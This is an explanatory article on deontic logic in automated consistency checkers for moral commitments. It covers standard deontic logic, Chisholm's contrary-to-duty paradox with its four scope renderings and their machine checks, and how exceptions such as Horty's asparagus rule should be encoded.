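# Contrary-to-duty obligations and deontic paradoxes in the automated formalization of moral commitments

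## What a consistency checker does with statements of obligation

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from the claim that someone ought to do something, and which such claims can be true together. Logicians and philosophers have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly by hand. More recently, it has been used in software. A language model can turn ordinary sentences into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that searches for contradictions among formulas, can test the result. Anyone with a list of moral commitments, such as a professional code or a chatbot's answers to ethical questions, can therefore use these tools to check whether the list is consistent.

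A consistency checker can give a wrong answer even when its solver works perfectly. In the well-known puzzles called the deontic paradoxes, sensible commitments and a seemingly natural translation into deontic logic produce a contradiction or a conclusion that nobody would accept. Logicians use these puzzles to test new systems. A checker that relies on the same translations will reproduce the contradictions and wrongly report that the commitments are inconsistent.

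### From sentences to a verdict

In most such checkers, a language model translates sentences into formulas, a solver tests the formulas, and the program turns the solver's answer into a report. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation of a product from Amazon's cloud division, describes this design as applied to staff handbooks and similar rule books. The system extracts rules from the document once. Language models then translate each new question and answer into the same vocabulary, and a solver checks the translation against the rules. The solver is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that such solvers typically pair a component for "and", "or" and "not" with another for a special subject such as arithmetic.

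Research systems add further stages. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, check whether an explanation supports an ethical conclusion. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Their program translates the text, checks the syntax and the consistency of the premises, and then attempts a proof. If the proof fails, the program sends the failed step back to the language model, which revises the explanation and tries again.

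Ann has promised to return Ben's book by Friday. Let k stand for "Ann returns the book by Friday" and h for "Ben has his book at the weekend". Assume that if she returns it, he has it, written k → h. This formula is false only when k is true and h is false. A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to the letters makes every formula in it true. The set {k → h, k} is satisfiable, since both letters can be true. Adding ¬h ("not h") makes it unsatisfiable, because the other two formulas imply h.

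The same computation can determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Premises *entail* a conclusion if no assignment makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A solver tests this by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If the enlarged set is unsatisfiable, the conclusion follows. For example, k → h and k entail h. An unsatisfiable set entails every formula, because no assignment makes all its members true.

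Commitments are *consistent* if they can all hold together. The solver checks only the formulas that translate them, so its result applies to the commitments only if the translation is faithful.

The user sees a label for one of these results. In the AWS product, "valid" means that the rules prove the claim, and "invalid" means that they contradict it. "Satisfiable" means that the claim could be true or false depending on unstated conditions, and "impossible" means that the premises conflict with the rules or the rules conflict with each other. Some systems also use the solver's result to repair a model's answers. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that extracts commitments from a model's successive answers and tests them together after each one. When the commitments clash, the solver supplies an "unsat core", a subset of the formulas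 that is unsatisfiable on its own, and the program uses it to locate the answers to repair.

Unlike the solver's step, the translation is not mathematically sound. AWS tells its customers that if they are sure of their rules and a test still gives an unexpected result, the translation is most likely at fault. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies another possible cause, an ambiguity in the source text that leaves no single correct translation.

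### A broken promise reported as a contradiction

The crudest way to translate "Ann ought to return the book by Friday" is to drop the "ought" and write k. If Friday passes and Ann has not returned the book, the record of facts includes ¬k. The solver finds k and ¬k jointly unsatisfiable, and the program reports that the commitments contradict the facts. But Ann can have a duty and break it without any contradiction, as people often do. This translation makes every broken duty look like an inconsistency. It also lets the solver infer from k, before Friday, that Ben will have his book at the weekend, although Ann's duty to return it does not guarantee that she will.

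This error turns up in current research. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) needed genuine moral dilemmas to train a language model at Google DeepMind. They had a larger model extract candidates from four classic novels and write each one for the SMT solver Z3 as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A candidate passed if P was satisfiable with each duty separately but not with both together, meaning that either duty could be fulfilled, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

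When the question is whether one course of action could fulfil two duties, it is reasonable to write each duty as the plain statement that someone fulfils it, but only if the premise leaves open what the agent did. The worked example in the researchers' prompt breaks this condition. In it, a man steals bread for his sister's starving child, and the premise asserts that the child is starving, that the man has no legal means of getting food, and that he has stolen the bread. The duty of compassion becomes "if the child is starving, the bread is stolen", and the duty to obey the law becomes "the bread is not stolen". The premise, P, contradicts the legal duty, D₂, so the example fails the test that the two be satisfiable together.

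In a batch of 130 dilemmas that a model generated without the novels, eight had a duty that was unsatisfiable given the premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give the same diagnosis, that the premise fixes a fact the duty negates. Their filter discards such cases, so they lose a few training examples to the error. A program with the same error that reports to a user would describe the law against theft as incoherent whenever somebody has stolen something.

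AWS warns its customers about writing rules with no "if" part, because such a rule becomes an axiom, something true in all circumstances. The bare statement "eligible for parental leave" makes everyone eligible, so any question from an employee who is not eligible returns "impossible". Likewise, if a duty is written as a bare statement, any case in which someone violates it returns "impossible".

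The mistake is also older than computers. In 1926 the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic, which implied that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, Karl Menger rejected this in 1939, and almost all later deontic logicians have agreed with him. McNamara's handbook chapter *Deontic Logic* calls it plainly self-defeating, and it is hard to disagree, since one of the words "ought" and "is" would be redundant if they were equivalent.

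Unlike most other constraints, such as the rule that a triangle has three sides, norms can typically be violated, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) note in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. (ASP is answer set programming, a language for writing rules that a solver can run.) A usable formal language must therefore let a duty and its breach be true together.

### Standard deontic logic

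Standard deontic logic (SDL), also known as the modal logic KD, is the system most people try first, and it meets this condition. It descends from a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright that turned deontic logic into a continuing field of research. Von Wright had noticed that "obligatory" and "permitted" relate to each other much as "necessary" and "possible" do. Others rebuilt his proposal as an ordinary modal logic, a logic with operators for necessity and related notions, and applied the operators to whole propositions rather than to actions, as von Wright had done.

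SDL adds one operator, O, to propositional logic, where Op means "it ought to be that p". It defines Pp, "it is permitted that p", as ¬O¬p. For example, Ann may return the book on Tuesday if and only if it is not the case that she ought not to. SDL represents Ann's broken promise as Ok together with ¬k, and this pair is satisfiable.

The reason lies in the meaning SDL gives to O. A possible world is a complete way things might be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything that ought to be the case in the given world is the case in them. Op is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. The actual world need not be one of them. Ann returns the book in every ideal world, so the actual world, in which she did not return it, is not ideal.

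Adding two axioms and one rule to propositional logic gives the whole system. The table also includes a rule that follows from these and causes the most trouble.

| Principle | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom K | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If it ought to be that Ann encloses a note if she returns the book, and she ought to return it, then she ought to enclose a note. |
| Axiom D | Op → ¬O¬p | If Ann ought to return the book, it is not so that she ought not to return it. |
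| Theorems are obligatory | If p is a theorem, so is Op | It ought to be that Ann returns the book or does not return it. |
| Inheritance rule | If p logically entails q, then Op entails Oq | If Ann ought to return the book and apologise, she ought to apologise. |

K holds because q is true in any ideal world where p → q and p are both true. D holds because SDL requires at least one ideal world. If p is obligatory, it is true in that world, so ¬p is false there and cannot be obligatory. The rule about theorems holds because a logical truth is true in every world, including the ideal ones.

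That last rule guarantees that something is always obligatory, so the checker will report a contradiction if a user tells it that nothing was obligatory before there were any rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) says that few have defended the rule on its merits; it is mainly a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of logics.

The inheritance rule takes two steps to derive. If p entails q, then p → q is a theorem. Theorems are obligatory, so O(p → q) is also a theorem, and K turns it into Op → Oq. Rejecting the inheritance rule therefore requires giving up K or the rule that theorems are obligatory, and in both cases the standard ideal-world semantics as well.

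In standard deontic logic (SDL), O(a ∧ b), "it ought to be that a and b", entails Oa, but Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, points out that some ethical theories reject this inference. Nair uses a case from Michael Zimmerman in which a man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. The best thing would be to accept and behave well, and the worst would be to accept and misbehave. He knows that he will misbehave if he accepts, though he could do otherwise. Actualists, who judge an act by what would in fact follow from it, deny that he ought to accept. They can still hold that he ought to accept and behave well, since doing both would have the best available outcome. SDL treats these two views as contradictory, so a consistency checker based on it would flag them. The actualists may be wrong, but a consistency check seems ill-suited to showing that.

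Building deontic principles into the logic still has advantages. "You are obliged to submit the assignment" should imply "you are permitted to submit it", but in first-order logic, the general-purpose logic most translation systems use, someone has to add that inference by hand. Farjami and colleagues observe that SDL includes it as axiom D. They also make the operator O usable with existing provers by encoding its possible-worlds semantics in a richer classical logic, where Op becomes roughly "for every ideal world w, p is true at w".

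### When two duties clash

Suppose Ann promises Jones to meet him on Friday and promises Smith not to meet Jones then. If m is "Ann meets Jones on Friday", she has the obligations Om and O¬m. For now, we use only K and the rule about theorems, without axiom D. Let q be any statement, such as "Ann burns down the library".

1. Om, from the promise to Jones.
2. O¬m, from the promise to Smith.
3. m → (¬m → q) is a theorem of propositional logic, since m and ¬m are never true together.
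4. So O(m → (¬m → q)) is a theorem as well.
5. K applied to lines 4 and 1 gives O(¬m → q).
6. K applied to lines 5 and 2 gives Oq.

It follows that Ann ought to burn down the library. The same argument with ¬q in place of q shows that she also ought not to. Once two duties conflict, everything is obligatory, which logicians call *deontic explosion*. The semantics gives the same result. No world contains both m and ¬m, so no world is ideal, and every proposition trivially holds in all the ideal worlds.

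A solver that uses K alone will still report that Ann's two promises are satisfiable, but it will also derive every possible duty from them. With axiom D added, Om implies ¬O¬m, which contradicts O¬m, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". By the corollary about unsatisfiable sets, every formula then follows, whether about facts or duties, so further inferences from the same premises are useless until someone removes the contradiction.

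Whether the checker should report "unsatisfiable" here depends on what the user wants to know. Ann cannot keep both promises. But people do make conflicting promises under pressure or by oversight, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they appear to incur both obligations. On that view, Om and O¬m accurately describe Ann's obligations for Friday, but SDL cannot represent both without contradiction.

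### False alarms, missed conflicts and absurd consequences

A *false alarm* is a reported contradiction that is not in the original commitments. The simplest case is Ann's broken promise, translated without "ought", but a false alarm can also come from how people read the formulas. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three language models about the same moral situations in varying words, converted the answers into modal and deontic formulas using Gemini and human annotators, and compared them in pairs. The highest average conflict rate was 78% of pairs, for questions about lying to a dying mother with dementia, in wording that stressed rules and duties.

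In their worked example from that group, the choice is morally correct under one answer if and only if motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision. Under the other, it is correct if and only if one ought to weigh honesty against protecting her from harm, with an eye to the long term. Together the answers make a description equivalent to an obligation, and Nokhiz and colleagues count the pair as inconsistent because the description and the obligation differ in meaning. But sentences with different meanings can both be true. If the choice is correct, the description is true and the obligation holds, then both formulas are true, so a solver would have returned "satisfiable". The answers may well differ in emphasis, but they do not contradict each other, so the 78% includes at least one consistent pair.

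A *missed conflict* is a real conflict that the checker passes as consistent. Suppose Ann has promised to meet a friend for lunch (m) and must also rush a choking child to hospital (c), and she cannot do both. The obvious translation is Om, Oc and the fact ¬(m ∧ c). These are consistent in SDL because the fact constrains only the actual world, so Ann can still do both in the ideal worlds. To register the conflict, the translator has to add O¬(m ∧ c), which rules out her doing both in the ideal worlds too. The crude translation catches this conflict without any addition, since m, c and ¬(m ∧ c) are unsatisfiable.

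A consistency checker also misses conflicts that its vocabulary cannot express. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may report the claim as valid.

An *absurd consequence* is a conclusion that follows from the formulas but that nobody who held the commitments would accept. It is the easiest failure to overlook, because the formulas may be satisfiable, and a program that tests only for contradictions will not detect it. The usual source is the inheritance rule, which is enough on its own to produce Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter yields a duty to mail it or burn it.

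Writing O in front of a duty prevents the crudest kind of false alarm, but not every kind. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm used four sentences to describe a man who ought to go to help his neighbours but does not. Anyone would accept the four sentences together, yet their most natural translation into SDL is a contradiction.

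## How Chisholm's four sentences become a contradiction

Chisholm wrote of "a certain man", whom later writers call Jones. The four sentences, lightly reworded, are:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells the neighbours he is coming.
3. If Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell them so.
4. Jones stays at home.

The duty to go is a *primary duty*, which holds before anything has gone wrong. The duty not to tell is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only if someone breaks a primary duty. Other contrary-to-duty obligations include the duty to apologise for a broken promise and the duty to pay a fine on an overdue library book.

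We can easily imagine all four sentences being true. Suppose a storm has flooded the neighbours' cellar and they need Jones's help. If he is coming, he should tell them, so that they don't ask somebody else. If he is not coming, he should not tell them that he is, because they would wait for him in vain. Jones behaves badly and stays at home, but the story is consistent. Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm’s Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, point out that people often incur a new duty by breaking an old one, and that such situations count as paradoxical only because they are hard to formalise.

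The sentences also seem *independent*, meaning that none of them follows from the other three. Jones's staying at home does not determine what he ought to do if he goes, since the neighbours might hate being telephoned. Similarly, his duty to go does not determine what he ought to do if he stays. For example, if a false promise of help would keep frightened neighbours calm until the fire brigade arrived, sentence 3 could be false while the others were true.

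In *Visualizing Kripke Models in LogiKEy*, Pasetto and Benzmüller (2025) describe both judgements as widely shared and require translations to respect them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists another possible reply, which is to give up the judgements and conclude that the four sentences are inconsistent or redundant, with the objection that nobody has an independent reason to doubt the judgements. People may sometimes contradict themselves when they talk about broken duties, but it would be surprising if they always did.

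### Four renderings in standard deontic logic

SDL has no special notation for a conditional duty, so a translator has to build one from O and the arrow. With *wide scope*, O(p → q), the "ought" covers the whole conditional. With *narrow scope*, p → Oq, it covers only the second part. Chisholm's set contains two conditional duties, so there are four combinations. Let g stand for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". Each column name gives the scope (W for wide, N for narrow) of the duty to tell, followed by that of the duty not to tell.

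| Sentence | WN | WW | NN | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He ought to go | Og | Og | Og | Og |
| 2. If he goes, he ought to tell | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → Ot | g → Ot |
| 3. If he stays, he ought not to tell | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) |
| 4. He stays | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |

WN follows the English most closely. Sentence 2 begins "It ought to be that if", which puts the "ought" outside the conditional, and sentence 3 has it inside. Saint-Croix and Thomason call Chisholm's phrasing somewhat tortured but agree that it suggests this pair of scopes. A language model that follows the word order will probably also produce WN.

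### The contradiction in WN

The derivation uses both axioms of SDL.

1. Og, from sentence 1.
2. O(g → t), from sentence 2.
3. Axiom K, applied to lines 2 and 1, gives Ot.
4. ¬g → O¬t, from sentence 3.
5. ¬g, from sentence 4.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give O¬t.
7. Axiom D, applied to line 3, gives ¬O¬t, which contradicts line 6.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, McNamara traces the contradiction to two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. *Deontic detachment* infers Oq from Op and "if p, ought q". Jones ought to go, and ought to tell if he goes, so he ought to tell (line 3). *Factual detachment* infers Oq from the fact p and "if p, ought q". Jones stays, and ought not to tell if he stays, so he ought not to tell (line 6). Wide scope permits only deontic detachment, and narrow scope permits only factual detachment. WN gives one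 conditional wide scope and the other narrow scope, so it permits one inference of each kind, and the two conclusions conflict.

The contradiction needs all four formulas. Any three are satisfiable, but they can still entail something absurd. Suppose someone tests the three duties before applying them to a case, so that ¬g is missing. By line 7, Jones has no duty not to tell. By line 4, he would have that duty if he stayed. It follows that he goes. This is absurd because a list of duties cannot prove that Jones does his duty.

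Leaving out sentence 1 instead gives a worse result. Lines 4 and 5 still give O¬t. The formula O(g → t) is equivalent to O(¬t → ¬g), so K gives O¬g. In SDL, then, two sensible rules about telling and the fact that Jones stays at home together imply that he ought not to help.

A solver that tests only for contradictions will pass either set of three. A rule book written in this form would therefore look sound until somebody broke a primary duty, and then the checker would report that the rules were inconsistent. The solver's unsat core would not help to locate the fault, because the smallest unsatisfiable subset is the whole set. A program that repairs contradictions by withdrawing a commitment would therefore prompt the user to give up one of the four sentences, even though all four are acceptable.

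Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, since line 7 no longer follows. Some philosophers want to drop it anyway, because they believe real moral dilemmas exist. But Ot and O¬t both remain, so Jones faces a dilemma that the story doesn't contain. K then makes everything obligatory, by the same argument that turned Ann's two promises into a duty to burn down the library. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both points as reasons against this repair.

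### The redundancies in WW, NN and NW

The other three renderings are consistent, because for each one there is a situation in which all its formulas are true. In each situation, Jones stays at home in the actual world and there is one ideal world. For WW, he goes and tells in the ideal world. For NN, he goes and does not tell. For NW, either ideal world works.

Each of them fails on independence instead, because of a peculiarity of the arrow: p → q is automatically true whenever p is false.

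In WW, the duty not to tell follows from the duty to go:

1. g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem of propositional logic, because if g is true then ¬g is false, and the conditional in brackets is automatically true.
2. So g logically entails ¬g → ¬t.
3. The inheritance rule turns this into Og → O(¬g → ¬t).
4. With Og, this gives O(¬g → ¬t), which is the WW version of sentence 3.

The same steps work with any formula in place of ¬t. They prove O(¬g → t), and they also prove that Jones ought to burn down the neighbours' barn if he stays at home, when SDL reads that sentence with wide scope. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement about what he does in an ideal world where he stays is vacuously true. Wide scope is therefore a poor way to write a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the formula is about the worlds in which nobody has broken the duty.

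In NN, the duty to tell follows from the fact that Jones stays at home. This takes only propositional logic:

1. ¬g → (g → Ot) is a theorem, because if ¬g is true then g is false, and g → Ot is automatically true.
2. With ¬g, this gives g → Ot, which is the NN version of sentence 2.

Again, the proof does not depend on the content of the duty. The same steps prove g → O¬t, so if Jones stays at home, it is true both that he ought to tell if he goes and that he ought not to tell if he goes.

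In NW, the duty to tell has narrow scope and the duty not to tell has wide scope. Both derivations apply unchanged, so both conditional duties are redundant and the solver gets information only from Og and ¬g.

The four formulas of WN are inconsistent but independent. Any three of them are satisfiable and together entail the negation of the fourth, so they cannot also entail the fourth. WW, NN and NW are each consistent, but in each at least one formula follows from the others.

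### Machine checks of the four renderings

These derivations are short enough to do by hand, but researchers have also run them by machine, most recently Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*. They teach the paradox to computer science and philosophy students at Bamberg using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. It can also search for proofs, and its model finder, Nitpick, searches for situations in which given formulas are true or a conjecture fails. Their results match those above: WN is inconsistent, WW makes sentence 3 follow from sentence 1, NN makes sentence 2 follow from sentence 4, and NW has both redundancies.

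Benzmüller and colleagues state these verdicts for a designated world, the one where the story takes place. In their encoding, a formula is a function from worlds to truth values, and asserting it as valid makes it true in every world. If a programmer asserted ¬g as valid, Jones would stay at home in the ideal worlds too. That contradicts Og, so all four renderings would be inconsistent for a reason unrelated to Chisholm's paradox.

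The researchers also used Nitpick to check whether sentence 4 follows from the three duties. It does not, and Nitpick returned a model in which the duties hold and Jones goes. Pasetto and Benzmüller had already run this test on all four renderings, to demonstrate a tool that draws Nitpick's output as a graph. The model they show for WN has a single world, in which Jones goes and tells. The test is weak, because WN passes it even though its three duties entail that Jones goes, which is the negation of sentence 4. Checking whether the *negation* of sentence 4 follows would have distinguished WN from the other three.

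The earliest of these machine tests still cited date from 2014 and used a theorem prover called Hyper. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) translated SDL into a description logic, a kind of logic for classifying and relating things, and then into a form that Hyper accepts. In their version of the story, a person ought not to steal, but does. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he does not steal, he ought not to be punished. Hyper found the mixed rendering that corresponds to WN inconsistent. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) tests only this rendering. The three-author paper also covers the counterparts of WW and NN, but not NW.

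Furbach and colleagues tested independence by replacing a formula in the set with its negation and having Hyper check the result for consistency, the usual test for entailment. This showed that one formula is redundant in each of the two consistent renderings. They still preferred NN because every conditional duty in it has the form p → Oq and because only in NN does a theft in the actual world lead to punishment in the ideal worlds.

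That is true, but the person does not steal in the ideal worlds, since he ought not to. NN therefore describes ideal worlds in which he is punished for a theft he did not commit. The paper's finding about what Hyper could do in 2014 holds up well, but its choice of rendering does not.

### Why a verdict of "consistent" is not enough

Some of the systems described earlier send a failed step back to the language model for another attempt. A program that did this whenever the solver reported "unsatisfiable" would reject WN, the rendering of Chisholm's sentences closest to the English, and accept whichever of the other three renderings came next. It would then tell the user that the four sentences are consistent, which is correct, but it would have checked formulas that misstate them.

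The problem appears when we ask whether Jones, who is sitting at home, should tell the neighbours he is coming. Most people who read the four sentences would say no.

- Under WW, he should. Og and O(g → t) give Ot whether or not he goes, and a user who adds O¬t as a further commitment gets a contradiction. In the version about theft, WW implies that the thief ought not to be punished.
- Under NN, he should not. But O¬t combines with Og into O(g ∧ ¬t), which means that he ought to turn up unannounced. Sentence 2 was there to rule that out.
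- Under NW, neither duty follows.

All three renderings are consistent, but each gives a different answer to the same simple question. A program that used only the solver's consistency check would therefore have no basis for choosing among them.

The independence test of Furbach and colleagues catches all three and takes one extra solver run for each commitment. Correctly translated commitments can also fail the test, because real commitments can be redundant. For example, a code may require employees to report an error and apologise for it, and later require them to apologise for it. One way to tell the cases apart is to test the opposite duty as well. The code's first rule does not entail that employees ought *not* to apologise, but in WW the duty to go entails both O(¬g → ¬t) and O(¬g → t). When a conditional duty and its opposite both follow from a consistent set, the formula has lost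 the content of the sentence.

These checks still cannot establish that a translation is faithful. In Benzmüller and colleagues' course, language models draft formalisations, Isabelle's provers and Nitpick check them, and the student judges whether the definitions and assumptions capture what the text means. Chisholm's set shows why the student's judgment is needed, because a solver cannot detect that sentence 3 was supposed to be a separate duty unless someone has specified this.

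### Carmo and Jones's requirements

In a 2002 handbook chapter, José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed requirements for a successful formalization, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as nine items. Applied to the example of Jones and his neighbours, they are as follows:

1. The formulas are consistent.
2. They are independent.
3. The treatment also works for examples that involve neither time nor action.
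4. The two conditional duties have the same logical form.
5. It is possible to derive Jones's *actual* duty, which is not to tell, given that he is staying.
6. It is possible to derive his *ideal* duty, which is to go and tell.
7. The formulas can express that Jones has broken a duty.
8. The treatment avoids the "pragmatic oddity", a duty to do what one should have done and also make up for not having done it.
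9. The form given to one sentence does not depend on the forms given to the others.

SDL meets the seventh, as it did for Ann's broken promise.

The third requirement rules out a repair that many people think of first, attaching times to the duties. This works for Ann because she has a duty to return the book until Friday and a duty to apologise only after that, so the two never conflict. But Jones would normally telephone before setting out, so the duty about telling applies before he has failed to go. McNamara makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and adds an example, adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which time and action play no part. There ought to be no dogs in a certain neighbourhood. It ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. Written in the manner of WN,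 these sentences contradict each other exactly as Chisholm's do, and attaching times to the duties does not remove the contradiction.

A broken promise illustrates the pragmatic oddity. Someone ought to keep a promise (k), does not keep it, and so ought to apologise for not keeping it (a). In SDL any two duties combine, because if k and a are each true in all the ideal worlds, so is k ∧ a. O(k ∧ a) therefore follows, meaning that the person ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. This is absurd but not contradictory, so a solver's consistency check will not flag it.

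Saint-Croix and Thomason show that the oddity arises even without conditionals. In their version, Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not go, so he ought to tell them that he is not going to help. In SDL, it follows that he ought to help them and tell them that he will not.

Saint-Croix and Thomason illustrate the problem with a card game. Jones chooses between a queen and a two, twice. Two queens pay $500, a queen followed by a two pays nothing, a two followed by a queen pays $250, and two twos pay $350. He ought to take the queen first. If he takes the two instead, he ought to take the two again, because $350 is now the most he can get. Each piece of advice is good when he receives it, but SDL combines them into advice to take the queen and then the two, the only sequence that pays nothing. Saint-Croix and Thomason conclude that "ought" depends on which options are still open,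 and that Jones's first choice changes those options.

Some requirements on the list are easier to accept than others. Consistency and independence come straight from how people understand the four sentences. The fifth and sixth assume a distinction between actual and ideal duties, which Carmo and Jones build into their own logic, along with a two-place operator for conditional duties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that logic meets all nine requirements, but it is doubtful whether "ought" has these two meanings in ordinary speech. Parent and van der Torre (2017) instead propose ten properties for methods of reasoning about norms. Two of these, factual detachment and the detection of violations, roughly match the fifth and seventh items here. Others, such as the replacement of equivalent formulas, concern how a logic behaves in general and have little to do with Chisholm's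 sentences.

The ninth requirement has the most direct consequences for anyone building a checker. A program that tries one scope after another until the solver reports no contradiction violates it, because the form of each sentence then depends on which other sentences are in the set. Adding a new rule could change the translation of all the old ones. Under the fourth requirement, a difference in word order, such as the one between sentences 2 and 3, does not justify a difference in logic. Together, the two requirements rule out WN and NW as policies for translating conditional duties and leave the two uniform ones, WW and NN, neither of which keeps the sentences independent.

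## Sorting conditional duties before translating them

A uniform policy does not make sense because "if p, you ought to q" does not always mean the same thing. Suppose a museum posts the notice "No photographs. If you take photographs, do not use a flash", and a visitor takes a photograph without a flash. She may have broken the first rule and kept the second, in which case a guard may ask her to leave. Or the second sentence may relax the first, in which case she has done nothing wrong. The wording fits both readings, but translating it into logic requires choosing one.

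Sentences of this form have at least four uses. Some state contrary-to-duty obligations, like Chisholm's sentence about what Jones ought to do if he stays at home. Some state an exception, a condition under which an earlier duty does not apply. Some introduce a rival duty stronger than the earlier one. Others give advice that is good only for a person who knows whether p is true.

To separate the first three uses, one can ask whether, when p holds, the earlier duty has been broken, has lapsed, or still applies but is outweighed by something more important. Hatschka and colleagues make sorting the first step of their method for encoding norms. They distinguish six kinds of duty: regular duties, conditional duties, duties with exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations, duties whose content is an "and", and duties whose content is an "or". They handle outweighing separately, in a later step,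 by ranking the duties.

### An exception: eating asparagus

The philosopher John Horty devised a small code of etiquette that has become a standard test for exceptions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, uses it in this form, slightly reworded:

1. You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. If your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

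A guest who eats asparagus with her fingers breaks no rule, because rule 1 does not apply to asparagus. Let e stand for "you eat with your fingers" and a for "your host serves asparagus". The problem is *strengthening the condition*, the inference from "if p, ought q" to "if p and r, ought q". The arrow always permits this inference, since (p ∧ r) → Oq is true whenever p → Oq is. A duty with no "if" part likewise applies in every circumstance.

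1. O¬e, from rule 1.
2. Strengthening gives a → O¬e.
3. a → Oe, from rule 3.
4. a, because the host serves asparagus.
5. Lines 2 and 4 give O¬e, and lines 3 and 4 give Oe.
6. By axiom D, Oe implies ¬O¬e, which contradicts line 5.

The checker wrongly reports that the rules of etiquette are inconsistent whenever asparagus is served. Leaving out line 4 makes the formulas satisfiable, but they then entail ¬a, so it follows from the rules of etiquette that no host serves asparagus.

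Giving rule 3 wide scope, O(a → e), removes the contradiction but produces a different absurdity. O(a → e) is equivalent to O(¬e → ¬a), so K and O¬e give O¬a, and hosts ought not to serve asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception", since asparagus is forbidden only because a rule makes an exception for it. The fallacy also arises in logics where "if p, ought q" means that q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. If one of the best worlds overall had asparagus, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so guests would eat with their fingers there. But nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, so none of those worlds has asparagus.

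A ban on strengthening would go too far. Guests who get asparagus should still put their napkins on their laps, which follows from strengthening rule 2. Even rule 1 should extend to asparagus if the code contains no rule 3. A child who hears only "don't eat with your fingers" will rightly assume that it covers asparagus. We therefore want to strengthen each duty as far as the other rules allow, so that adding a rule can remove a conclusion.

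For a short code, a translator can do this by hand by writing rule 1 as ¬a → O¬e. This removes the contradiction and leaves the napkin rule unchanged. But the form of rule 1 now depends on rule 3, which violates Carmo and Jones's ninth requirement, and the translator has to edit an old rule for every new exception.

Exceptions missing from the old rule cause trouble in ordinary cases. Saint-Croix and Thomason describe a man who has received a bill for cleaning a carpet. He ought to pay if he has received the bill, but he ought not to pay if he has received it and the carpet was not cleaned. Suppose we write both rules with narrow scope and add that the bill has arrived. The first rule implies that he ought to pay. If the carpet had not been cleaned, the second would imply that he ought not to, and axiom D rules out having both obligations. A solver would therefore infer from the bill's arrival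 that the carpet had been cleaned.

Software that handles exceptions automatically can make the opposite mistake. In some systems, the asparagus rule removes the general duty not to eat with one's fingers, even for dinners without asparagus. Parent calls this the *drowning effect* and points out that it obstructs compliance checking, since a program cannot find a breach of a duty that no longer holds in its model. Parent solves this by ranking worlds both by how ideal they are and by how normal they are. A dinner where guests eat asparagus with their fingers can then be just as ideal as one where there is no asparagus and nobody eats with their fingers, but less normal.

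### A breach and an exception in one rule book

A white fence around a holiday cottage is a different matter. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, give an example with three regulations:

1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. If a cottage has a fence anyway, the fence must be white.
3. If a cottage stands by the sea, its owner may put up a fence.

Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and rule 3 is an exception. An inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1 and must pay any fine for that violation. The owner of a fenced cottage by the sea owes no fine.

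| Cottage | Fence | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Inland | None | None |
| Inland | White | Rule 1 |
| Inland | Green | Rules 1 and 2 |
| By the sea | None, white or green | None |

The last row goes slightly beyond the wording, since rule 2 does not mention the sea. Hatschka and colleagues read rule 2 as a way to limit the damage when someone breaks rule 1, so a cottage exempt from rule 1 is also exempt from rule 2. Dong, van der Torre and Yu use the same condition in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, where a claim to a remedy arises only if someone has failed to fulfil the primary duty and no exception applies. If a translator records the exception for rule 1 but not for rule 2, the translation will treat a green fence by the sea as a violation.

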